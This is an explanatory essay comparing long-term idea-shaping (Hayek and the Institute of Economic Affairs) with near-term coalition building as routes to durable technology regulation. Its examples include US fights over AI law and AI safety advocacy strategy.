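# Slow idea-shaping and near-term political coalitions as routes to lasting technology regulation

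## The two routes, and what it means for a rule to last

Governments regulate technologies through statutes, agency rules, executive orders and treaties. People who want lasting rules broadly have two routes. They can try to shape what experts, judges and officials believe, and expect rules to follow in time. Or they can gather every group that will back a particular rule now, whatever its reasons, and win the vote.

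The American law-and-economics movement took the first route, and its work was not tied to any bill. In 1974 the foundation of the industrialist John Olin gave $100,000 to Henry Manne's center at the University of Miami, which taught economics to lawyers. By the time the foundation closed in 2005, it had spent more than $68 million on the field, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. From 1976 to 1998 the center also ran a two-week economics course for federal judges, with money from businesses and foundations. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) reports that 40% of federal judges had attended by 1990.

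The second route can work within weeks. In May 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who leads the Senate Commerce Committee, floated a moratorium on state AI laws at a hearing, the Daily Herald reported. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. So did a group of parents whose children had died as a result of online harms. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. Some opponents cared about children online and others about the powers of the states, but they only had to agree that the moratorium should be removed.

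Bills can pass on a similar timetable. The tech trade group CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a committee hearing on March 4, 2026. By May 7, CCIA was asking the governor to veto the bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Idea-shaping is the use of research, teaching, publishing and training to change what influential people believe about a problem and its remedies, without aiming at a particular bill. Its audience is often an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and remedies and whom governments consult. Coalition politics means bringing together groups with different motives behind a particular rule, candidate or vote, and trading concessions to win.

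### Speed and method are separate

The judges' course was slow and worked on beliefs, while the moratorium fight was fast and worked through an alliance. These differences in speed and method need not go together.

Alliances can take years to build. In a 2011 Stanford Social Innovation Review article on how foundations should judge advocacy, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt describe the preparation for the 2010 US health care law. For years beforehand, foundations supported roundtables where small business and other groups that could block reform looked for common ground. Nonsmokers' groups built up their local campaigns with similar patience. But beliefs can shift within a single legislative fight. Doctors had spent decades building support in their profession for comparative effectiveness standards, which steer patients toward the treatments that work best. Nobody had done the same work among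 the public, and opponents successfully recast the idea as "death panels".

| | Slow: years or decades | Fast: weeks or months |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | The economics course for federal judges, 1976–1998 | The "death panels" charge against US health care reform |
| Alliances | Roundtables of interest groups before the 2010 health care law | The campaign against the moratorium on state AI laws, May–July 2025 |

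The top right cell is the weakest fit, because the people who talked of death panels were focused on a specific bill and were trying to persuade voters more than experts. But the table helps separate the effect of a method from the effect of time, which are often confused. If a twenty-year teaching program has more lasting effects than a two-month campaign, the difference may be due to the teaching or to the extra time. An alliance that worked for just as long might have done as well.

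Advocates also have limited control over how fast they move. The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without seeming extreme. A policy window is a short period in which a change that was politically impossible can pass. Policy windows often open after a sudden, visible event, such as a disaster, draws attention to the problem (a "focusing event"). Idea-shaping mostly aims to move the Overton window, and coalition politics to pass something before a policy window closes. Teles and Schmitt point out that a cause can stall for decades and then advance suddenly. Their example is the 2010 repeal of "don't ask, don't tell", the ban on openly gay people serving in the US military, which came after long years of persuasion and litigation and so can count as slow or fast depending on whether those years are included.

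### Three tests of a durable rule

A durable rule is still in force, enforced and achieving its purpose after the government that made it has left office. A rule can meet some of these conditions but not others.

The first test is whether the rule is still on the books, at close to its original strength. Scholars have no agreed minimum period, though many use at least one electoral cycle, according to *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a book on European climate policy. This is the easiest test to check, but it tells us the least. In 2017 congressional Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act but cut the penalty for going without insurance to $0. The requirement to have insurance stayed in the statute but failed the second test, enforcement.

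The third test is whether the rule still has the effect its makers wanted. Welfare benefits that nobody adjusts for inflation lose value every year without a vote, which political scientists call drift. Making a rule harder to amend protects it from opponents, but also makes it harder for supporters to update when circumstances change. *The Quest for Durability* similarly separates a policy's instruments, goals and outcomes because each can survive without the others. Enforcement needs its own test because an agency can lose its inspectors while the instrument and goal remain unchanged on paper.

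None of this makes durability good in itself. Farm and transport policies that entrench pollution have lasted very well.

### How rules end

Rules fail these tests in at least seven ways:

- Repeal: a legislature votes the rule away. The Republican Congresses of the late 1990s did this to the national speed limit and to Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a landmark welfare program.
- Court ruling: judges strike the rule down. For federal statutes this is rare. The Supreme Court nullified 167 acts of Congress between 1791 and 2010, by the count of Emenaker, in *Constitutional Interpretation and Congressional Overrides*, though the pace has picked up since 1960.
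- Executive rescission: a president revokes an order, or an agency withdraws its own rule.
- Treaty withdrawal: a country leaves the agreement.
- Starved enforcement: legislators cut the budget or officials cut the staff, and nobody is left to apply the rule.
- Preemption: a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own, often stricter, rules. In California alone the 2025 moratorium threatened 20 AI laws and 30 more proposals, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). A milder version sets a federal "floor", under which more protective state laws survive.
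- Obsolescence: the rule stands still while the technology moves. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House in 2026, covers only developers who train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, a rule like that will miss them.

How easily a rule can be undone depends heavily on its legal form. In the United States, executive orders are the easiest to undo, because a later president can generally revoke any earlier one (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in 2009 (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, 2024).

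An agency rule takes more work to remove. The agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and answer the significant ones, and it must repeat this process to rescind the rule. It has become less clear how much protection this gives. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes agencies skipping the comment stage by invoking exceptions, especially the one for "good cause", which courts have treated as an emergency procedure. A court may later throw out the resulting changes, but many take effect at once, and companies given extended deadlines will already have had the extra time. Congress can also cancel recent agency rules by resolution. It had done so 16 times in 2025 at the time of the Competitive Enterprise Institute's count in *Half of 2025's public laws are Biden rule killers*.

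Statutes are the hardest rules to undo. In *Undoing Past Policies*, which draws on a book written with Nathaniel Birkhead, the political scientist Jordan Ragusa gives three reasons. Lawmakers writing a new law can adjust it and trade favors until they have a majority, while a repeal is close to take-it-or-leave-it. Groups that benefit from the law organize to keep it. And the party that passed it will defend it as part of its brand, whatever its merits. Ragusa and Birkhead sorted sixty years of congressional bills into five types and found that repeals were the least likely to pass. The risk of repeal is greatest in a law's first ten years and drops sharply after that. These findings cover only formal repeal, which is an important limit for regulation, since Ragusa notes that Congress can get much the same result by amending a program, defunding it or letting it lapse.

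Treaties are easier for the United States to leave than to join. Joining one takes the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but the Constitution has no provision for leaving, and in practice presidents withdraw on their own. George W. Bush did so with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced its exit from the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, expect the courts to stay out of it, as they did in earlier cases. The Paris Agreement never went to the Senate, and the country has joined and left it twice. Congress has passed a law against unilateral withdrawal from NATO. According to Sokol (2026), in *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*, it appears to be the first such law for any treaty, and no directly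 controlling precedent settles whether it would hold.

### What a rule does to its own politics

A rule's protection comes from both its legal form and the people who defend it. Policy feedback is the effect a rule has on later politics, such as creating groups that gain from keeping it. The standard example is Social Security, which gave older Americans money and a shared interest in the program. They organized, fought off cuts and then campaigned for larger benefits.

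A pension gives a lot to a definite group of people, whereas a safety or pollution rule usually puts heavy costs on a few companies and spreads modest benefits over everyone else. *The Quest for Durability* argues that rules of this kind are more likely to produce negative feedback, where the losers organize and the winners barely notice. Governments in Canada, Australia, Spain, Germany and the United States have all retreated from climate policies they had adopted. Yet some reforms that hurt powerful interests do last. Airline deregulation and tradable permits for sulfur dioxide did, while the celebrated tax reform of 1986 was gradually undone. Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk*, finds that the lasting reforms replaced the old arrangement of interests around a policy with a new one.

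Feedback can work against the people who wanted the rule. Lock-in here means that an early, weak rule makes a stronger one harder to pass later. According to Teles and Schmitt, a modest law can let politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem, and it can use up the energy of the volunteers who pushed for it. An early success may also mobilize opponents. A weak rule can therefore last and still be a loss for those who wanted a strong one.

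### Why the record is hard to read

Tracing lasting rules back to their origins does not show which route works more often, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. Much of the research on policy feedback has taken this approach, and *The Quest for Durability* criticizes it for missing the "non-cases", policies that passed and then failed to endure. As an invented example, suppose 200 campaigns each spend twenty years on ideas and 10 of them lead to a lasting rule, while 20 alliances each push a bill and 10 of those lead to a lasting rule. A historian who starts from the 20 lasting rules will find ten from each route and conclude that the routes work equally well, even though 5% of the campaigns succeeded and 50% of the alliances did.

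Failed campaigns can look much like successful ones. Teles and Schmitt compare the health care campaign with the one for cap and trade, a plan to limit carbon emissions by issuing tradable permits. Both took a decade or more, had ample money and won over parts of business. The health care campaign ended in a law, while the cap and trade bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt concede that the difference may have been mostly "dumb luck", and they think most advocacy looks more like cap and trade.

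Campaigns also use both routes. The health care effort had university research, think-tank plans, the roundtables and a grassroots operation with tens of millions of dollars set aside for it as early as 2007. People can therefore credit either the ideas or the alliance for the result.

Participants' accounts are poor guides to which part mattered. After the moratorium vote, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America credited pressure from a wide range of advocacy groups. Cruz blamed China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, among others, but left out the Republican governors and attorneys general who had opposed him, as PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* noted. The 99 to 1 tally is also a poor measure of how close the fight was, because Cruz himself voted to strip the moratorium in the end, and a compromise for a five-year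 version had still been possible hours earlier.

Ideally, we would know the persistence effect, which is how much more likely a policy is to be in force years later because it passed when it did. Estimating it requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the same rule, or a better one, would have passed five years later anyway. History rarely allows this comparison. The closest cases are those where something close to chance decided who got the treatment, as when a popular course for judges filled its places first come, first served, or when a measure passed or failed by a few votes.

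## The case for changing ideas first

In 1949 the economist Friedrich Hayek wanted to revive free-market liberalism but believed that his side was losing. The ablest university teachers he met were more likely than not to be socialists. In *The Intellectuals and Socialism*, he tried to work out how socialists had gained this influence so that liberals could do the same. He concluded that they had won over intellectuals long before they had any power.

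### Hayek's theory of influence

He called this class the "secondhand dealers in ideas". It includes journalists, teachers, ministers, novelists and cartoonists, along with scientists and doctors when they speak outside their own field. A dealer has to talk readily about many subjects and hear of new ideas before his audience does, but he need not be an expert or even especially intelligent. Everyone depends on these dealers for knowledge outside their own work, so the dealers filter what the public learns according to their own convictions.

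Employers can do little to stop intellectuals from spreading their views. Hayek pointed to newspapers with capitalist owners and universities with conservative governors that had still moved opinion toward socialism, because the staff believed in it and had discretion in their daily work. He thought the same was true of government, where intellectuals usually carry out the policies politicians set, and their decisions on detail often determine a policy's effect.

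In his telling, socialism began with theorists, and workers adopted it only after intellectuals had spent a long time persuading them. Germany's more active intellectuals were thinking in socialist terms by the end of the nineteenth century, and those of England and France by about the First World War. After that it was "merely a question of time" before their views governed politics. A small circle has often settled an issue through argument before the public sees a battle of interests over it.

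Hayek did not say how long a new idea takes to shape policy, but his rival John Maynard Keynes had implied in *The General Theory* (1936) that it takes about a generation. Keynes wrote that few people take up new economic or political theories after the age of twenty-five or thirty. Officials and politicians therefore tend to act on what they learned when young, and a new idea shapes policy when the people who learned it as students reach high office.

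Hayek advised offering intellectuals a grand vision and leaving the compromises to politicians. He argued that intellectuals judge a proposal by how well it fits their general picture of the world, and that technical details bore them. Free trade might still excite them, but a "reasonable freedom of trade" never would. Bold demands also make smaller ones look moderate. Hayek noticed that people who assume the truth lies in the middle will accept almost any socialist proposal once somebody advocates a more extreme one, which is much the same idea as the Overton window.

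Working to change ideas first means giving up influence today. An adviser who wants people in power to listen has to seem practical, and this discourages the speculation that could change opinion later. Hayek thought that people who gave up such speculation for influence failed even by their own standards. They kept finding that the modest reform they wanted had become impossible, because opinion had moved and they had done nothing to guide it.

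He was wary of alliances but did not rule them out. He quoted the historian Lord Acton, who wrote that sincere friends of freedom had always been rare and had won by joining forces with people who wanted something else. Acton considered such alliances always dangerous and sometimes disastrous, since they could give opponents fair grounds for attack. Quoting him was quite a concession, because if Acton was right, even freedom's victories needed coalitions, and the disagreement is over what should come first and how much harm an alliance does.

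### From theory to institutions

Hayek had already begun the practical work. In April 1947, 39 people from ten countries met at his invitation near Mont Pèlerin in Switzerland and formed the Mont Pelerin Society, a group of free-market thinkers. In their *Statement of Aims* (1947), they declared that an ideological movement "must be met by intellectual argument" and renounced propaganda and party politics. They agreed on little of the detail. When some of them defended progressive income taxes, Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, told the others "You're all a bunch of socialists!", according to Butler (2020) in *Removing Obstacles on the Road to Economic Freedom*. A small American foundation, the Volker Fund, gave the society money and helped to pay Hayek's salary at the University of Chicago for ten years, according to The Nation's *Mountain Views*.

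The best-known convert was Antony Fisher, a former fighter pilot who had read Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* in *Reader's Digest*. He went to see Hayek and asked whether he should enter politics. As Fisher remembered it, Hayek told him to reach the teachers and writers first, because the politicians would follow. Hayek could never recall the meeting, according to John Blundell's introduction to Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom with The Intellectuals and Socialism* (2005). Blundell dates the meeting to 1945, while Moore (2025), in *Waging the War of Ideas*, dates it to 1947.

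Fisher, who made his money in factory-farmed chickens, set up the Institute of Economic Affairs in London in 1955. In *Waging the War of Ideas*, Blundell (2015), who later ran the Institute, describes how Ralph Harris and Arthur Seldon published short, readable studies by economists and sent them to the press, universities and schools. Charity law ruled out lobbying, which they disliked anyway. Seldon compared the Institute to artillery that would shell the intellectuals from a distance, leaving others to do the infantry's work later. Harris and Seldon refused government money and warned companies that donating would give them no say over what the Institute published. Seldon also kept the Institute from aligning with one party, and estimated that about a fifth of his authors leaned left.

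### Borrowing the method

People with quite different aims have since studied this strategy. *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* (Vaughan, 2016) draws lessons for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. (Hayek's movement is often called neoliberal.) Vaughan advised them to develop intellectual talent, as the free-market movement did when it paid for promising thinkers to study at places like Chicago. Effective altruists had mostly looked for people their existing organizations might hire. Vaughan also thought they should offer a utopian vision and be ready to work for decades, since the neoliberals had needed about forty years.

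The essay's warnings are as useful as its advice. Vaughan notes that successful movements nearly always rewrite their own history, and that this one was lucky. Without the Falklands War, Britain's Labour Party might have recovered in the early 1980s. A utopian vision can also stop people checking their claims. Someone who believes markets are the only path to freedom, for example, will hardly care whether markets work.

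In *Beyond Neoliberalism*, Larry Kramer wanted to use the method against the free-market ideas it had spread. Kramer, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, a large American grantmaker, wrote the memo for its board after the 2016 election. He argued that free-market thinking could no longer solve the country's problems and that philanthropy should help build a replacement. He admired how Hayek's funders had worked. They backed people more than projects, spread their funding, accepted goals that nobody could measure well and, above all, were patient. Kramer thought the result might be "the single most successful example of effective philanthropy in history".

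He did not recommend an exact copy. Persuading the elite was once enough to change a society, he wrote, but leaders now have to persuade ordinary citizens too. He also noted that the free-market movement had been building alliances with businesses, churches and broadcasters since the 1950s. Its history therefore doesn't clearly show that ideas can work without coalitions.

Hewlett eventually gave about $60 million to this effort, according to an article by the historian Quinn Slobodian, as summarized by Econlib, a free-market economics site. In spring 2019 the foundation supported a special issue of the journal *Democracy*, and less than two years later several of its contributors had jobs in the Biden administration. The Econlib writer, a member of the Mont Pelerin Society, doubts that this was Hayek's method, since the leading free-market theorists stayed out of government. Most such jobs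 end with the administration, so getting them is better evidence of access than of a lasting change in belief.

### The argument as premises

All these writers rely on some version of the following argument:

1. What influential people believe limits what politicians can do.
2. Argument and training can change those beliefs.
3. The new beliefs outlast the government of the day.
4. Later governments reverse laws that passed without such beliefs behind them.

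Anyone who wants a durable rule should therefore change beliefs first. All four premises are empirical, but they are not equally easy to test.

The claim that beliefs limit politicians becomes true by definition if we infer the limits of acceptable opinion from what politicians do, because then no politician can exceed them. Testing the claim requires measuring beliefs separately and then checking whether politicians' votes follow them. Kramer makes the weaker and more plausible claim that ideas put "a thumb on the scale", and he points out that plenty of regulation survived the free-market decades.

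The easiest of these questions to study is whether training changes elite beliefs. Researchers can compare people who have taken a course with similar people who have not yet taken it, as they did with the economics course for American judges.

Kramer's best evidence that beliefs last is what opponents did when they took office. Bill Clinton and Tony Blair led parties of the left, yet both accepted that markets should usually come first. Similarly, the Republican Richard Nixon called himself a Keynesian in 1971, but the Keynesian consensus collapsed soon afterward, when high inflation and high unemployment arrived together. A shared belief can outlast several governments and still fail when it no longer explains events. Opponents can also copy the method. Fisher wanted to do for the other parties what the Fabian Society, a socialist group, had done for Labour, and Kramer then borrowed the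 method from Fisher's side.

The claim that laws passed without prior agreement get reversed has the weakest support. Its best example is the contrast between two British governments. Edward Heath's Conservatives won on a free-market platform in 1970, but within eighteen months he was rescuing failing industries and controlling prices and wages. Margaret Thatcher won on a similar platform in 1979 and kept to it. Blundell credits the change in intellectual atmosphere between the two elections, and he gives the Institute a large part in that change. But this compares only two governments, and a great deal else happened in the nine years between the elections.

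The Institute's own history also contains a counterexample. In 1960 it published a paper by the economist Basil Yamey against resale price maintenance, which let manufacturers stop shops from discounting their goods. Yamey estimated that the practice cost shoppers £180 million a year. Heath, then the minister for trade, got a law against the practice through Parliament in 1964, despite furious opposition from small shopkeepers. Free-market economists were still, in Harris's words, "a scorned, dismissed, heretical minority" at the time. The Conservatives lost power that year, but the reform survived. The rarity of repeals in Congress also counts against the claim.

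Even if all four premises were true, they would not show that beliefs have to change before laws do. A law can create its own supporters, as Social Security did, so passing one early may be the quicker way to change minds. The best reply is Hayek's point that the officials applying such a law will not believe in it and can make it ineffective without changing its text. This is a serious worry for technology rules, which leave so much to the agency's discretion. But addressing it would mean persuading a few hundred regulators, which is a much smaller job than persuading the intellectuals.

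### Objections and replies

The theory is hard to prove wrong. Keynes wrote that ideas win "soon or late", and Hayek that it is a question of time, so a defender can always say that an idea that has failed so far needs more time. After thirty years Harris admitted that the Institute had made no progress on health, education or social security, but added that "in the long run we cannot lose on welfare".

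Apparent successes are just as hard to interpret. In 1996 the governor of New Zealand's central bank, Donald Brash, gave a lecture at the Institute on his country's market reforms. He said the reforms had a Hayekian flavor, but that their architects scarcely knew of Hayek and he himself had read nothing by him before the invitation. Blundell, in his introduction to Hayek, treats this as a striking demonstration of Hayek's influence. Keynes had said that practical men are usually the unknowing "slaves of some defunct economist", and on that view someone who has never heard of an economist is as good an example of his influence as a devoted student.

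A defender can answer that parts of the theory do make risky predictions. Hayek said that a change among intellectuals comes before any country's turn to socialism, so a single country that turned socialist without such a change would count against him. He also wrote that once the more active intellectuals convert, the spread of their beliefs is "almost automatic and irresistible". In 1949 he thought that planning attracted American intellectuals as strongly as it had ever attracted those in Germany or England. The United States elected Ronald Reagan in 1980, so either the spread of these beliefs could be resisted or the intellectuals had changed their minds by then.

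By the movement's own account, most of the dealers had not been converted. The Econlib writer says that the overwhelming majority of journalists and schoolteachers were still socialists at the height of Reagan's and Thatcher's power, and that free-market journalists had gone from none to "some". In his foreword to the Hayek volume, the economist Walter Williams calls universities the last bastion of entrenched socialism. This is a problem for Hayek's theory, because if policy moved toward markets while most of the dealers kept their views, converting them was not necessary.

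One reply is that the middle of the debate had shifted. Smith, in *Intellectuals and Libertarianism*, thinks that fewer intellectuals favor outright socialism now than in 1949 and that more are libertarians. Another reply is that a minority can be enough if it includes the right editors and advisers and has a worked-out alternative ready when a crisis comes, as the economist Milton Friedman recommended. Both replies are reasonable, but they give up Hayek's original mechanism. They also leave open the possibility that the movement won because of its allies. The Nation argues that Hayek's circle was never as isolated as it felt, because parts of business and the political class already agreed with it. According to the Econlib writer, Hayek later grew more critical of his own strategy and came to think that human instincts and biases make market ideas hard for anyone to accept.

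The most practical objection is the delay. Thatcher took office 32 years after the Mont Pelerin meeting. Kramer accepts that his own project could take decades, move backward at times and be hard to assess. He replies that foundations can wait, because they have endowments and answer to nobody, and that the benefits would be large. The reform of resale prices took only four years, but it dealt with one narrow practice and a minister backed it.

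Waiting is riskier with technology, because a detailed rule drafted at the start of a thirty-year campaign would probably be obsolete by the end. A general principle, such as making companies prove that a product is safe before they sell it, could last that long, and Hayek expected intellectuals to spread ideas of this sort. Someone would still have to turn the principle into thresholds and inspections, and Hayek said that such details bored intellectuals.

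## The case for building coalitions now

People who would build coalitions first disagree with Hayek about what prevents good rules. A company that expects to lose money from a rule will fight it, however good the research behind it. On this view, advocates of regulation mainly lack the political strength to defeat such companies, and more research won't give it to them.

Jason Green-Lowe made this argument in a series of posts in 2025, when he was executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. Better techniques for making AI reliable spread with little help, he wrote, because companies want reliable products. He argued that better regulation doesn't spread this way because companies have good reason to oppose any rule that would slow them down. A company that releases a risky model early keeps the profits,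 while everyone shares the harm if something goes wrong. By his count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024.

A congressional staffer may never have time to finish reading a proposal, even one they have no objection to. Green-Lowe imagines a staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six areas of policy, each with twenty topics and twenty-five proposals per topic. That leaves an hour a year for each proposal, and he thinks interruptions cut it to 20 or 30 minutes. Politicians also prefer to back bills that look likely to pass. An advocate therefore needs allies to help show that voters, donors and most interest groups outside the industry would at least accept the bill.

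### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe thinks the AI safety movement has hired the wrong mix of people for this work. Using staff pages and LinkedIn profiles, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He sorted people mainly by job title and left out government employees, technical safety researchers and his own staff of ten. He did not publish the list, but researchers would still outnumber advocates even if his counts were off by a fairly large amount. He calculates that if every researcher spent a tenth of the week on advocacy and did it half as well as a professional, the ratio would still be almost three to one.

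Green-Lowe calls this ratio backwards because research only helps through the people who use it. A builder with a crew of 1,000 should employ a surveyor, since a better layout helps the whole crew, but in a crew of two both people should be putting up walls. He ranks work by how many steps it is from changing AI companies' incentives. Legislators and regulators change them directly, advocates are one step away, people who draft bills are two, people who comment on proposals are three, and people who write general papers about AI risk are four. He would put 10 or 20% of the field into drafting and most of the rest into advocacy.

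He also offers a formula in which the value of the field's work is roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. The formula alone doesn't justify having more advocates than researchers. If Q grows in proportion to the number of researchers and P in proportion to the number of advocates, the product is largest when the two groups are equal. His 258 people would do best as 129 of each, and the split he found achieves about two-thirds of that maximum. To justify an advocate majority, he also has to assume that the field already has a large stock of usable ideas. He believes it does, and describes a backlog of "orphaned" proposals that nobody has taken to Congress.

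The comparison with surveyors is also weak because it includes only the movement's own advocates as users of its research. Congressional staff, state legislators, unions and child safety groups can use the research too, so it may have many more than 56 users.

### Reasons to wait, and Green-Lowe's replies

Some people want more research first because nobody knows which rules would help. Green-Lowe answers that a few measures are worth having whatever the research finds. For example, he argues that a developer should have to get a second opinion before releasing a billion-dollar model. It could come from an auditor, an insurer, a regulator, the developer's own defense lawyer, or a safety researcher with whistleblower protection. He estimates that the strict regime CAIP proposed would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. He values a 0.1% chance of preventing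 a billion deaths at $1 trillion, counting each life at $1 million. On these figures, even a tiny reduction in risk would be worth the money. However, they do not show that the regime would reduce the risk, and they leave out the possibility that a poor law would hinder a better one.

Technical thresholds also go out of date. He replies that a law that becomes obsolete will still have protected people until then, and CAIP's bill would have created an office to keep the thresholds current.

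He is less worried that advocacy will backfire. Industry lobbyists will notice an AI safety bill whenever somebody introduces it, so he thinks the bill only brings existing opposition into the open. Silence has a drawback too, because the public would later ask why experts who expected a disaster had done nothing about it. The argument is convincing about lobbyists, whose job is to watch for bills, but less so about politicians with no settled view, who may take a side only because a fight has started.

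Green-Lowe also does not expect the movement to become stronger by waiting, because people learn advocacy by doing it. In May 2025 he estimated that a bill with massive support could produce working regulations by October 2027. That support did not exist, and building it might take three years, which would delay the regulations until 2030. By then, he feared, AI companies might be too powerful for the government to restrain. He wanted donors to double or triple the budgets of advocacy groups and to promise several years of funding, so that experienced lobbyists with mortgages would take the jobs.

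The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) itself did not get the money. It had held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices in two years when it shut down in 2025, and it announced the closure in *AI Policy Weekly #77*. The series had begun as a fundraising appeal, so its author had an obvious interest in the conclusion.

### Persuading a thousand people

A year later Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, reached a similar conclusion in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He cites the same figure of 3.6 researchers per advocate, so both writers rely on one count. He mainly argues that governments and companies already know of many useful measures but do not apply them. For example, the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a dangerous pathogen, but the screening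 is still not mandatory.

Segerie blames a lack of conviction among policymakers, which he measures on a scale with four levels:

- Level 0: they know that serious people think there is a big problem.
- Level 1: they are convinced that AI threatens human survival.
- Level 2: they actively push for safety.
- Level 3: they push for it even when this is costly or leaves them isolated.

He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums have not reached Level 0. About 40 members of the US Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). He put only about three of them at Level 3.

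He found the same omission in the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. The string "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. But searching for exact words is a poor way to measure concern. A commenter had an AI model check every submission and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something close to it. Segerie added the correction but kept the narrower claim that only about ten submissions discussed extinction or a permanent loss of human power.

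Segerie's remedy is to talk repeatedly to the 100 or so people who set the direction of AI policy worldwide and the 1,000 around them, including advisers, officials, think-tank staff and leading journalists. He does not expect much from a single meeting. A study he cites, by Broockman and Kalla, found that ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He thinks people come to believe a claim when several independent sources repeat it, and he wants funders to stop treating repetition as waste.

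The list describes persuasion, and Hayek would have recognized much of it. Segerie would rather policymakers understood the danger than adopted a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it, because nobody can defend such a rule once it becomes inconvenient. This is close to the claim that laws last only when shared beliefs support them.

The dispute over advocacy and research is therefore different from the one over coalitions and ideas. An advocate can work entirely on changing minds, and a researcher can help a coalition by polling voters or drafting its bill. A shortage of advocates may mean that officials hear too little about AI risk, but it does not show that the movement has too few allies.

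Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* distinguishes two options. Advocates can try to make governments care more about AI safety, or they can take governments' interest as fixed and look for policies that also serve something governments already want. For instance, using AI to develop vaccines faster would appeal to ministers who want innovation and also help against engineered pathogens. Whittlestone insists that the other benefit be genuine, because advocates who invent one are deceiving their allies. Only the second option is coalition politics in the full sense, because it doesn't require anyone to change their mind about AI risk.

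### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

Constitutional lawyers call this kind of bargain an "incompletely theorized agreement". The parties agree on what to do without settling why. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends such agreements when people share an urgent practical problem and cannot resolve their disagreement soon. It cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies accepted.

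Stix and Maas had in mind a split among people who work on AI policy. One camp, often called AI ethics, concentrates on present harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance. The other, AI safety, worries more about what far more capable systems might do later. Stix and Maas list policies that both camps could support, including limits on military AI and measures against AI-made disinformation. For example, people who fear for the next election can back the same disinformation law as people who fear that a future government will use AI to make its values permanent.

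The groups in a coalition have to agree on something specific, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. A statement that developers should be responsible is too vague, because each side could interpret it differently. Stix and Maas call such a statement the worst of both worlds, since it discourages the groups from arguing out their differences and produces no policy. The goal of the campaign against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was easily specific enough.

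Some advocates want the two camps to form a much closer alliance because they think the camps' fears have a common cause. In their view, a few companies are deciding how much risk everyone else must bear, whether today's AI is close to surpassing us or only imitates understanding and does harm because people trust it too much. If the root problem is these companies' unaccountable power, both camps should want to curb it through liability for harms, competition law, copyright suits and controls on computing power. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* also treats concentrated power as common ground and urges campaigners to go to unions, churches and town halls. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the field's only way to get what it wants.

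Groups that agree on the problem may still want different remedies, though. Someone who fears superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) might accept a licensing system that leaves three large, closely watched developers. Someone who fears corporate power would see those three companies as the problem. Breaking them up might reduce their political influence but leave more competitors racing each other. The two camps can campaign together against the companies for some time before they have to choose between these remedies.

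The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 drew support from beyond these two camps, including from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) describes a long list of demands. Some are concrete, such as criminal penalties for executives behind prohibited systems and a right for users to have their data deleted from training sets. Others, such as the demand that AI empower its users, are the kind of principle Stix and Maas warn about.

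### What an alliance can cost

Joining a coalition can require a group to keep quiet about the concern that led it to join. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for red lines on AI. The drafters feared that officials would dismiss the submission if it mentioned a risk the officials doubted, so the final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

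An alliance can also be too broad to do anything new. Leicht, in *the flood*, calls the alliance that defeated the moratorium "almost impossibly broad" and doubts that anyone could redirect it. Most of its members, such as labor unions and child safety groups, would never let the federal government override state AI laws in return for narrow federal safety rules. To pass a law, an alliance has to agree on the text and on what to give up for it, which it doesn't have to do to block a bill. The 99 to 1 vote is therefore weak evidence that the same groups could write a federal AI law together.

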